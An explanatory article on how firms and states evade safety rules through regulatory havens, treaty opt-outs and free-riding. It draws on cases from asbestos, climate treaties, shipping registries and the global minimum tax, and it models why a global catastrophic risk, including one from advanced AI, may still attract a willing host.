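# Free-riding and regulatory exit in global risk governance: can a safety rule work if some jurisdictions opt out?

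## What it means to opt out of a safety rule

Free-riding and regulatory exit are ways firms and governments get around rules that protect people from shared dangers. Regulatory exit means moving an activity, or its legal home, to a place where a rule does not apply. Free-riding means benefiting from protection that others provide without contributing to it. Both are possible because no such rule applies everywhere. A law binds firms within one jurisdiction (a territory or body of law, usually a state, with its own power to make and enforce rules), and a treaty binds the states that accept it. Both problems have long existed in pollution control, shipping and disarmament, and they now arise in proposals to regulate advanced AI.

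### A factory and a treaty

In June 1972 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered asbestos manufacturers to reduce the dust in their plants from 5 million to 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air within four years. The next year Amatex, a textile firm based in Norristown, Pennsylvania, closed a yarn mill it had opened only in 1967. It went on making asbestos textiles at Agua Prieta, just over the Mexican border from Arizona, and soon at another plant in Ciudad Juárez, across from El Paso. Mexico had no specific rules on asbestos at work, and the first fine for a plant without warning posters or protective equipment was at most 1,000 pesos, about $45. *Industries Export Hazards* (Castleman, 1978) reports that by 1975 the border plants supplied roughly a quarter of US asbestos textile imports. A journalist who visited Agua Prieta in 1977 saw asbestos waste strewn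 along the road where children walked to school.

The story makes the law's role in the move look a little clearer than it is. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, wrote that Amatex only had to cross the border to avoid regulation. But the Agua Prieta plant dates from 1969, three years before the dust limit, and the company did not leave the United States entirely. The Texas Observer (1978) reported that its New Hampshire factory finally complied in 1977, after some very bad inspections. Amatex seems to have shifted work to a plant it already had in Mexico when the American rules tightened.

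The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that required developed countries, but not developing ones, to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels. In March 2001, President George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed the treaty because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy (Bush 2001, *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*). The treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter (Council on Foreign Relations, *UN Climate Talks* timeline).

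Amatex avoided OSHA's asbestos limit by leaving the jurisdiction where it applied. The limit had bound the company without its agreement, and it continued to bind every asbestos plant that stayed. The United States was never under the Kyoto limits, and its government only had to withhold consent to remain free of them.

The two dangers also differ in whom they reach. Asbestos dust harms the people near it, so when production moved, the hazard moved from workers in Pennsylvania to workers and families in Mexico. Warming reaches every country no matter where the coal burns. By refusing Kyoto, the United States avoided the cost of cutting emissions, but it was still exposed to warming and stood to benefit from any cuts the members made. The asbestos firm wanted to get rid of a cost, whereas the United States is usually said to have wanted other countries to bear the cost of cutting emissions.

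Bush, however, objected that China and India would contribute nothing while Americans paid. A government may stay out because it hopes to free-ride or because it expects others to, and the two motives look the same from the outside.

A firm's exit also depends on what states do, since Amatex needed somewhere to move. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by regulating it less, a term Castleman was using by 1978. A holdout is a state that does not join an agreement, or leaves it. A holdout can become a haven if firms start moving there, but not every holdout does. A country can also be a haven because it has not legislated, as Mexico was for asbestos.

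### Three ways to be outside a rule

A state can stay out from the beginning, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. The United States had never ratified the protocol, so its 2001 decision was not a withdrawal, although the Council on Foreign Relations calls it one.

A state can also join a treaty and later leave. On 27 January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and its membership ended a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). It has since given notice that it will leave the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, but it remains a member until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). No other state has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The United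 States was the first industrialised country to ratify it.

Finally, a state can remain a member and not comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, in 1972 and ratified it in 1975 (NTI, *Russia Biological Overview*). When it signed, it was beginning a massive expansion of its germ-weapons programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some under a nominally civilian organisation, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

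The states that keep the rule can see when another state refuses to join, and can decide whether to go ahead without it. They also get notice when a member withdraws, though often after they have spent money on the assumption that everyone would stay. Secret cheating is worse in one respect, because the honest members keep complying without the protection the rule was meant to give them, and may not find out for years.

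Legal status is also a poor guide to conduct. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected that if countries kept their promises, the world would be 2.6°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation, 0.1°C more than it had estimated a year earlier. It attributed the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised figures for past emissions, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *UN projections say world is losing ground*. Its projection for the path the world is actually on stayed at 2.8°C, so the visible effect of the withdrawal was the loss of a promise. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, but the United States was still legally a party to the agreement that year.

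Some states belong to a treaty without taking on its burdens. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may join with a reservation, a declaration that excludes certain provisions for itself. The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions targets for most of its members, so they could comply without cutting emissions. A treaty may also require so little that membership means hardly anything. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, and FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, asked whether such agreements achieve real cooperation or only record what each country would have done anyway.

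### What outsiders get, and what moves to them

A global public good is a benefit that no state can be excluded from and that one state's use does not reduce. In a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) counts clean air and the eradication of a disease among the purest examples. Anomaly adds that pure cases are rare, but that in most impure cases too, when many parties have to share a burden, each has a reason to pass it to someone else.

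A global catastrophic risk is one that could severely harm people in every part of the world. A rule that lowers such a risk provides a global public good, which benefits outsiders as well as members. The American asbestos limit, by contrast, protected workers in American plants but did not benefit weavers in Mexico.

Leakage is the part of a regulated activity that reappears outside the rule's reach because of the rule. If a law ends 100 tonnes of dangerous production at home and 30 tonnes start up abroad as a result, leakage is 30 percent, and world production still falls by 70 tonnes. It is hard to establish how much of a shift the rule caused. Before 1970 almost all American imports of asbestos textiles came from Canada, Europe and Japan, by Castleman's figures. By 1976 Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil were sending nearly 4.5 million pounds a year, while the older suppliers had stayed at around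 3 million. Some of that growth was surely leakage, but cheap labour would have caused some of it anyway. The cause is also hard to separate in South Korea, whose asbestos textile plants moved to countries without regulations in the early 1990s. *The Asbestos Ban in Korea from a Grassroots Perspective* says that they closed because they were no longer competitive.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory provides the standard explanation of why a state might leave a danger alone even though it is exposed too. Suppose that two countries, A and B, face a danger that either can reduce. Acting costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of them, because neither can keep the extra safety to itself. If both act, each receives benefits of 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. If only A acts, A has a net loss of 1 and B gains 2 at no cost. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

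| | B controls the danger | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A controls the danger** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B controls the danger, A gets 1 by controlling it too and 2 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A gets −1 by controlling the danger alone and 0 by doing nothing. So A does better by doing nothing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 0, when both could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

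The table shows both motives from the Kyoto story. A country that moves from 1 to 2 is free-riding. A country that moves from −1 to 0 is doing what Bush said he wanted, which was to avoid paying while others did nothing. Reassurance addresses only the second motive, because even if A believes B's promise to act, A still gains by doing nothing.

If one country's effort costs it *c* and brings each of the two countries a benefit *b*, the dilemma holds only when *b* < *c* < 2*b*. When *c* is above 2*b*, control is not worth the money even for the two together, and when *c* is below *b*, each country would act alone out of self-interest. The game takes *b* and *c* as given, so judging whether a particular catastrophe is bad enough to push *b* above *c* requires evidence about that catastrophe.

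A penalty could make countries cooperate. If each country had to pay 2 for failing to act, the 2 in the table would fall to 0 and the 0 to −2, and acting would be the better choice in every case. FAO's version of the game also uses a penalty. The game also assumes that countries choose once, at the same moment, and never meet again, whereas real governments deal with each other repeatedly. In models with many countries that have some room to respond to one another, cooperation does somewhat better, though often not by much. A more basic problem is that someone has to collect the penalty.

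### Why no one can make a state join

A court can collect what is owed within a country, but treaty obligations between countries generally depend on consent. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, and Article 35 requires an outsider to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by its terms. It must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has fully consented must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Article 52 voids any treaty that a state accepted under an unlawful threat or use of force, so members cannot lawfully secure full participation by force.

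A treaty rule can sometimes bind states that never joined the treaty. Article 38 allows for such a rule to become custom, a general practice that states accept as law, but a newly negotiated emissions cap or testing requirement will rarely have that standing. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or even force against a state, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order, and those five include some of the states whose refusal would matter most. Treaty members cannot forbid a state to stay out, but they can make refusal expensive through economic pressure, which Article 52 does not mention. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, threatened outsiders with trade sanctions, and Anomaly credits those sanctions with solving the treaty's free-rider problem.

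Consent does not guarantee enforcement either. An injured state can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, as FAO points out, but it cannot make the offender defend itself there, and no one can force the offender to accept a punishment. For the victims of a serious breach, the main remedy in treaty law is release from their own obligations. They may agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, and if the breach radically changes every member's position, any one of them may stop complying. That is a real threat in a trade deal, but an odd punishment in a treaty against a worldwide danger, because members who drop their own controls in response increase the risk to themselves as well as to the offender.

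No higher authority can compel states to keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members keep it and outsiders stay out because each finds that in its own interest. A self-enforcing agreement need not be large or ambitious, and may include only three states while all the others free-ride.

### Which opt-outs matter

A dissatisfied party can leave a group, or stay and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in a 1970 book, which Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* summarises. The asbestos industry used both. Amatex closed a mill, and when OSHA proposed a still lower dust limit in 1975, the industry used studies to argue that most steps in textile manufacture could not meet it.

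Whether a safety rule fails when jurisdictions opt out depends on how much of the danger they control, not just on how many of them there are. Monaco and Montenegro, in Anomaly's example, emit too little for their absence from a climate treaty to make a difference, whereas eradicating polio requires every country. The outcome also depends on whether the outsiders' absence draws activity away from the members or persuades other states to leave.

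When a danger is worldwide, those who opt out of a safety rule are still exposed to the danger, so they have less reason to opt out. But each opt-out also does more harm to those who stay, because the damage does not stop at the haven's border. The dust in Agua Prieta did not reach Pennsylvania, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory there could have. This raises the question of which opt-outs a safety rule can survive.

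## How firms escape local safety rules, and how often they do

### When moving pays

A firm that loses money under a safety rule can comply, close, press for a weaker rule or leave. Let C be the cost of complying, M the cost of moving, and L the profit on the business it would lose by moving. Leaving pays when

C > M + L.

C rises with the strictness of the rule and with the chance that an inspector will catch a firm breaking it. M is high for a firm with an expensive plant it cannot sell or trained staff who will not move with it. It was low for Amatex, which already had a plant in Mexico. It is lowest where a rule depends on a firm's legal home, because the firm only has to file papers to move. L is high when goods are costly to ship, when customers want their supplier nearby, or when the home market rejects goods made to a lower standard. Cheap labour in the new place can make L negative,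 and the firm may then have a reason to move even without the rule.

Whether a firm moves also depends on how long it expects the other country to go without the rule. Suppose that complying would cost a factory $3 million a year, and that moving would cost $20 million once and $1 million a year in lost profit. Moving would save $2 million a year, so it would take ten years to pay for itself. An owner who expects the new country to adopt the same rule within five years will keep the factory where it is.

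Medical work can be easy to move, because patients will travel for it. Minicircle, a start-up from Austin, Texas, took an experimental gene therapy to Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán where businesses can choose the regulations they work under. The therapy is meant to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. In the United States the company would have needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before injecting anyone. In Próspera it ran a small trial and then sold the injections for about $25,000, and in 2023 the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson traveled there for one. The legal basis for such havens can be insecure. In 2024 Honduras's supreme court struck down the law behind these zones, although Próspera kept operating.

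### Does pollution control drive industry abroad?

Single cases cannot show how common such moves are. Pollution control offers better evidence, because economists have argued for decades about a "pollution haven effect", the tendency of strict rules to push dirty production into other countries.

Early studies found hardly any effect. Some even found that industries with high pollution-control costs were leading exporters. The usual explanation was that pollution control is only a small part of a firm's costs. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, replied that even a small cost was likely to have some effect, and blamed the earlier studies' methods.

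Most early studies compared industries or countries at one point in time, which can hide the effect of strict laws on where firms locate. For example, a region with cheap power and a good harbour might attract smelters, then pass strict pollution laws because of them. The data would show strict laws alongside dirty industry, and the laws would appear to drive no firms away.

A subtler problem is that the usual measure of strictness, an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it adds, can fall when imports rise, even if regulation hasn't changed. In Levinson and Taylor's model, each sector contains many industries, some dirtier than others, and each industry produces where its unit cost, including pollution taxes, is lower. If foreign production becomes cheaper for a reason unrelated to regulation, the dirtiest industries remaining at home leave first because they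 gain most from the lower pollution tax abroad. Imports rise, but the sector's average spending on pollution control falls because the industries that stay are cleaner. The data then seem to link high imports with light regulation, the opposite of the relationship researchers are looking for.

Levinson and Taylor tracked changes within about 130 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. A 1 percent rise in an industry's pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.2 percent rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4 percent rise from Canada. When they used the location of polluting industries across the United States to isolate the effect of regulation, the estimates rose to 0.4 percent for Mexico and 0.6 percent for Canada. The larger effect for Canada does not quite fit the popular picture of pollution havens.

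These costs roughly doubled over the period as a share of value added. Trade grew far more, by over 300 percent with Canada and over 600 percent with Mexico, so for the average industry the change in net imports due to regulation was only about a tenth of the growth in trade. The average hides a lot. In an earlier version of the paper, Levinson and Taylor (2004), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, put the figure at more than half for the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest. A large number of newer studies also support the idea that strict rules send dirty production abroad, according to Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*

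Industries differ greatly in what they would lose by leaving. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, found that about 22 percent of the output of the world's five dirtiest industries was traded internationally in 2009, compared with 5 percent for the five cleanest. This gives some support to the worry about havens. But the dirtiest category, electricity, gas and water supply, traded only 2 percent of its output. A power station has to stay connected to its customers, so a government can regulate it strictly with little risk that it will leave.

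When some countries cut greenhouse gas emissions, emissions elsewhere can rise, an effect called leakage. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies and found that most estimates of leakage lay between 5 and 25 percent of the cuts, with an average of 14 percent, when the regulating countries took no measures at the border. Some of this leakage occurs without firms moving, because when a group of countries burns less oil and coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more.

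Studies of past climate rules have found mixed results. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied trade among 40 countries and found that those with binding Kyoto targets came to import about 8 percent more carbon embodied in goods from countries without them. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market caused leakage in manufacturing during its early years. But that market gave factories many of their permits for free, which kept C low, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a high carbon price.

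### Ships and their flags

A ship can change its nationality without leaving the dock. On the high seas, it is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose the flag. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* explains that most of the leading registries are open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships with minimal nationality requirements. Critics call these registers flags of convenience.

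At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, but the largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. Liberia's register had 447 million deadweight tons of capacity, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registers hold 55 percent of world tonnage and that only 789 ships sail under the flag of Greece, the biggest shipowning country.

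For shipping, then, M is close to zero, and more than half the industry has taken advantage of that. Safety rules survive because merchant ships make money by calling at ports, and the state where a port lies can inspect any ship that enters. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum, which other regions have copied. Inspectors can hold a ship until its owner repairs the faults they find, and can ban one that keeps failing. The main international convention on pollution from ships also requires its members to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than their own. An owner can still escape the flag state's inspectors, but would have to give up good ports to avoid inspection by other states.

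Inspectors also choose which ships to board partly by the record of the flag, so ships from a careless registry lose time. This gives open registers a commercial reason to keep bad ships out. In January 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, rated flag states on 19 criteria, including port-inspection records and treaties ratified. The five largest open registers each had at most one negative mark, as did Japan and Greece, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The ratings deserve some caution because shipowners are grading registries they use themselves, and ratifying a treaty takes little effort. The inspection records are stronger evidence because they come from port officials.

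Port inspection works less well on ships that can avoid strict ports. "Flag-hopping" and the "shadow fleet" of ships that trade outside normal oversight grew as sanctions and regulations tightened, according to *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*. A tanker carrying sanctioned oil needs only one port willing to load it and another willing to receive it. Some ships do not have a real flag. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is drawing up registration guidelines partly to deal with fraudulent registries, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they will not be mandatory.

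### When a large market's rules spread

Ports give regulators leverage over shipowners, who cannot do without them. Access to customers can give regulators similar leverage over other firms. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other places, which he called the California effect. Carmakers would not give up the California market, and once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere.

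The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", by which the European Union's rules shape products worldwide. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulatory target that cannot move away, and a product that is costly to make in several versions. Consumers are less able to move away than capital is. A bank can book a loan in another country, but a company that wants German customers has to sell in Germany.

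*International Governance*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes two ways EU rules can spread abroad. Companies may apply EU standards everywhere because a single version is cheaper, or other governments may pass similar laws. The first is less secure because it lasts only as long as a single version remains cheaper. When an EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. A company may also withhold a product from a market it decides is not worth the trouble, as some AI developers have done.

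A more serious limit is that a rule about a product does not necessarily control how a firm makes it. A car sold in California has to meet California's exhaust limits wherever it was built. The American asbestos limit applied to the air in American workshops, so it did not cover yarn spun in Agua Prieta, even though that yarn was sold in the United States and looked the same to buyers there as yarn spun in Pennsylvania. To cover such goods, a government would have to make imports depend on how they were produced, which would involve inspections abroad and trade penalties.

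### A tax that follows the company

Governments designed the global minimum tax, which is not a safety rule, on the assumption that tax havens would exist. It is meant to make multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, oversees the rules, which tax lawyers call Pillar Two.

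Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 2 percent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and physical assets, the group owes a "top-up" of €13 million. Three kinds of rule decide who collects it:

- The haven can charge the top-up itself.
- If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can charge it, under the "income inclusion rule".
- If the parent's country does not either, other countries where the group operates can charge it, under the "undertaxed profits rule".

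The group pays €15 million in every case, so the haven can no longer save it any money by keeping its tax at 2 percent. Keeping that rate would also give €13 million to another country's treasury, so the haven's best response is to raise its tax. Monaco's parliament did this on 3 December 2026, when it passed a 15 percent minimum tax so that another country could not collect the difference (Povey, 2026, *Large multinationals face new minimum tax in Monaco*).

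Havens have gained from the tax so far. Guernsey now expects about £250 million from its first three years, more than double the earlier estimate of £120 million, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). Its treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinational companies were relocating, as quoted by Speck (2026) in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* Parkinson also expects receipts to fall after two or three years as business models adapt. In Bermuda, the number of exempted companies, which foreigners use for business abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years, according to Kent (2026) in *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*. The timing alone does not show that the tax caused the drop.

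Whether companies pay more tax and gain less by shifting profits is a better test of the rule than what havens earn. The OECD study *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. Groups covered by the tax paid higher effective rates, and the study found little sign of lost jobs or investment. Leigh Thomas, reporting on the study for Reuters in July 2026, put the tax's first-year revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion. In separate modelling, the OECD (2026), which sponsored the tax, estimated that it would eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent, so more than half of the shifting would continue.

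Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that revenue from the minimum tax was about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. Michel expects investment to fall later, and argues that countries could have achieved much the same result if each had taxed its own multinationals. The first two points are fair warnings about a single year of data. The third overlooks that a group might move its headquarters if only its home country charged the tax. The undertaxed profits rule is meant to remove the benefit of moving.

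That rule was also the one that could reach companies from a country that refused to take part, as the United States did. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reports that President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, objecting to "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income", and that his administration threatened to retaliate. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals, on the grounds that US law already taxed their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The wider group of countries behind the tax put the exemption into effect on 5 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026).

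The exemption lets American groups opt out of the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, but they still owe any top-up tax that a host country collects for itself, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*. A large enough American company in Monaco will therefore pay Monaco's new tax. But a haven that charges no top-up no longer loses revenue on American companies to third countries, so it is under less pressure to raise its rate. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign earnings, which narrows this gap.

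By late 2026 the system had survived the American exit in this reduced form. More than 60 jurisdictions had applied the tax, Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation, and havens were still joining. Skadden (2026) notes that the OECD has promised a review by 2029, which could change the American exemption. The design coped well with small havens, which had little power to resist, but the United States got an exemption because it had the power to punish the other states.

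### Who is safer after a firm leaves

A safety regulator may still achieve its aim when a factory moves abroad, whereas a tax authority loses when profits do. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, and much of the burden fell on plants that recycle car batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Mexican recycling plants increased production, and newborns' health worsened within two miles of them, compared with areas slightly farther away.

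The American rule harmed families near those Mexican plants, but families near the American plants had cleaner air whether the owner installed better filters or sent the batteries to Mexico. Lead dust settles close to where it is released, and when a hazard is local in this way, the home population is still protected if a firm leaves.

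## Does a risk to everyone remove the reason to escape?

Other hazards can spread far beyond the plant. A virus that escaped from a laboratory and spread easily between people would endanger the laboratory's neighbours, the country it had moved from and the owners who had moved it. One hopeful argument about safety rules is that if moving gets no one out of danger, firms may have less reason to move and other countries less reason to let them in.

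### The argument in four steps

1. A haven for a local hazard sells its tolerance of a harm that other places avoid. Mexico put up with asbestos dust in the 1970s and got the textile jobs.
2. Under a global risk, the firm that moves, the state that receives it and the state it leaves all stay exposed.
3. So no one buys safety by moving, and every state has its own reason to regulate.
4. So rules against global risks should be harder to evade than rules against local ones.

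*Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1995) models two regions setting taxes on a plant that pollutes only its surroundings. If people mind the pollution enough, each region wants the plant to be in the other, and both raise their pollution taxes until the firm gives up. If people mind it less, the regions undercut each other's taxes to attract the plant. Rauscher's *Environmental regulation and the location of polluting industries* also found that competition among several countries for one plant could make taxes either too low or too high. A firm whose hazard is local can therefore escape strict rules only where a government wants the plant more than it minds the harm.

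The weak point in the argument is the claim that no one becomes safer by moving. The claim is true, but danger to a firm's owners has little effect on its decision to leave. Amatex shifted work to Mexico to save the cost of dust control, and the workers in Pennsylvania became safer when the mill closed. If the risk is global, moving the work does not make the home population safer, but the firm still saves money. Whether it can leave then depends on whether some state will take it.

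Spreading the harm across many states can make a host more willing to accept a dangerous activity. Suppose an activity earns its host 5 and causes expected harm of 20. If all the harm falls on the host, it refuses. If twenty states share the harm equally, the host bears only 1 and accepts. Richter, Runkel and Schmidt found a similar contrast in *Strategic Environmental Policy and the Mobility of Firms*, which models countries setting emissions taxes on firms that can move. When pollution was purely local, the countries set the taxes that were best for all of them without any agreement. When it crossed borders, they set taxes that were too low, and lower than they would have been without trade.

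The hopeful argument therefore depends on the size of the catastrophe. A host state is more willing to accept a harm that other states share, unless the harm is so great that even its own share is too much.

### When hosting still pays

Imagine twenty equal states, each of which would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A state that hosts a certain activity earns 5. The table shows what happens as the activity raises the probability of catastrophe by larger amounts.

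| Added risk | Host's expected loss | Host's net result | World's expected loss | World's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | +4.9 | 2 | +3 |
| 0.1% | 1 | +4 | 20 | −15 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 | 100 | −95 |
| 1% | 10 | −5 | 200 | −195 |

At a risk of 0.01 percent, hosting benefits the world as a whole. At 1 percent, the host would lose by hosting and so refuses, which is consistent with the hopeful argument. At 0.1 percent, the host gains 4 but the world as a whole loses 15.

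To find the limits of that middle range, let G be the gain from hosting, D the loss to each state in a catastrophe, n the number of states and p the added probability. The host expects to lose pD, so hosting pays as long as p is below G/D. The world expects to lose npD, so it is worse off once p is above G/(nD). A haven therefore pays although the world loses when

G/(nD) < p < G/D.

In the example, activities with an added risk between 0.025 percent and 0.5 percent suit the host but not the world. The upper limit is always n times the lower one. Making the catastrophe twice as bad halves both limits, so hosts reject more activities, but the ratio between the limits stays the same. Dividing the world into smaller states increases that ratio. If 200 states shared the same total loss, each would lose only 100, and a host would accept any added risk up to 5 percent.

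Small additions to the risk can also build up. Suppose each of the twenty states hosts one activity that adds 0.1 percent. Each state earns 5, but the combined risk is now about 2 percent, which costs each state 20. All are 15 worse off than if none had hosted, yet any state that stopped alone would lose 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each state earns income as a haven instead of saving money by not controlling a danger.

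In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh makes the same complaint about frontier technologies in general. He argues that firms and states capture much of the gain but "bear only a fraction of the downside".

The host does not always keep the whole gain, though. A new vaccine, for example, may help people everywhere. If the activity that adds 0.1 percent also brought a benefit of 2 to each of the other nineteen states, each would come out 1 ahead after its expected loss of 1. The conflict is sharpest when the host keeps the profits but other states share the danger.

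### "Someone else will host it anyway"

So far, the host has compared hosting the activity with the activity not happening at all. A government may instead believe that if it refuses, the firm will move to a neighboring jurisdiction.

A state on its own would refuse the activity that adds 1 percent. But if another state is certain to accept it, the first state faces an expected loss of 10 whether it hosts or refuses, and hosting also brings an income of 5. Its exposure to the danger therefore no longer gives it any reason to refuse.

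The belief does not have to be certain to have this effect. If there is a probability q that another state would take the activity, then hosting adds only (1 − q)p to the risk, and it pays as long as

p < G/((1 − q)D).

When q is 90 percent, the limit rises from 0.5 percent to 5 percent. The other states would then expect to lose a combined 950 so that the host could gain 5.

The first of two good replies to this excuse is that it may become true only because states believe it. At 1 percent, a state that expects the other nineteen to refuse will also refuse, because it would lose 5 by hosting. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if it expects enough others to do so. A credible promise from the others to refuse would therefore be enough to stop a state from hosting, whereas at 0.1 percent each state would host even if it trusted all the rest.

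The other reply is that the excuse works only when a single activity will take place at only one site. If a second state could open a laboratory as well, the first state's laboratory adds its own 1 percent to the risk, and the excuse is wrong. Governments have a motive to obscure this difference, especially when they want an activity for the power it might give them over rivals, as they may with advanced AI.

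The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story shows how hard it is to judge what others will do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that in 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He at first meant to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and by telling colleagues he started the British bomb project. He was right that other physicists were doing similar experiments, but he later concluded that the German threat, which had seemed to justify speaking out, had been exaggerated, and he left the Manhattan Project.

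### The most optimistic state decides

The example also assumes that everyone knows the added risk. Real governments have to estimate it, and they will disagree.

Suppose the true risk is 1 percent, so a well-informed state would refuse to host the activity. Suppose also that each of the twenty states has a 10 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 0.5 percent and agreeing to host. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. There is therefore about an 88 percent chance that at least one state agrees, even though nine in ten can be expected to judge the risk correctly.

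When any one member of a group can take a step that affects them all, the member with the most optimistic estimate of its benefits decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins and pays too much.

In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each agent sees that value plus a random error. Each acts if its own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, then one agent wrongly goes ahead with a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability

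1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a clearly bad idea. A single agent then goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty.

These agents all want what is best for the whole group, and their estimates are not biased on average. The curse would therefore remain even if every state counted harm to foreigners as fully as harm to its own people. In one of the paper's imagined cases, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and does it, and the world's temperature falls by almost a degree.

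In a real case on a smaller scale, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them. Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

AI researchers disagree enough about today's dangers for the curse to matter. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers on the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent. A government that wanted to host a risky project could find qualified people who agreed with it.

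An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it. A state that finds it is the only one willing to host should treat the others' refusal as evidence that it has missed something. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be if they cannot confer and the true values of initiatives vary about as much as the errors in their estimates. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the initiative's value to be above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A majority vote would do better because the middle opinion would decide the outcome instead of the most extreme one.

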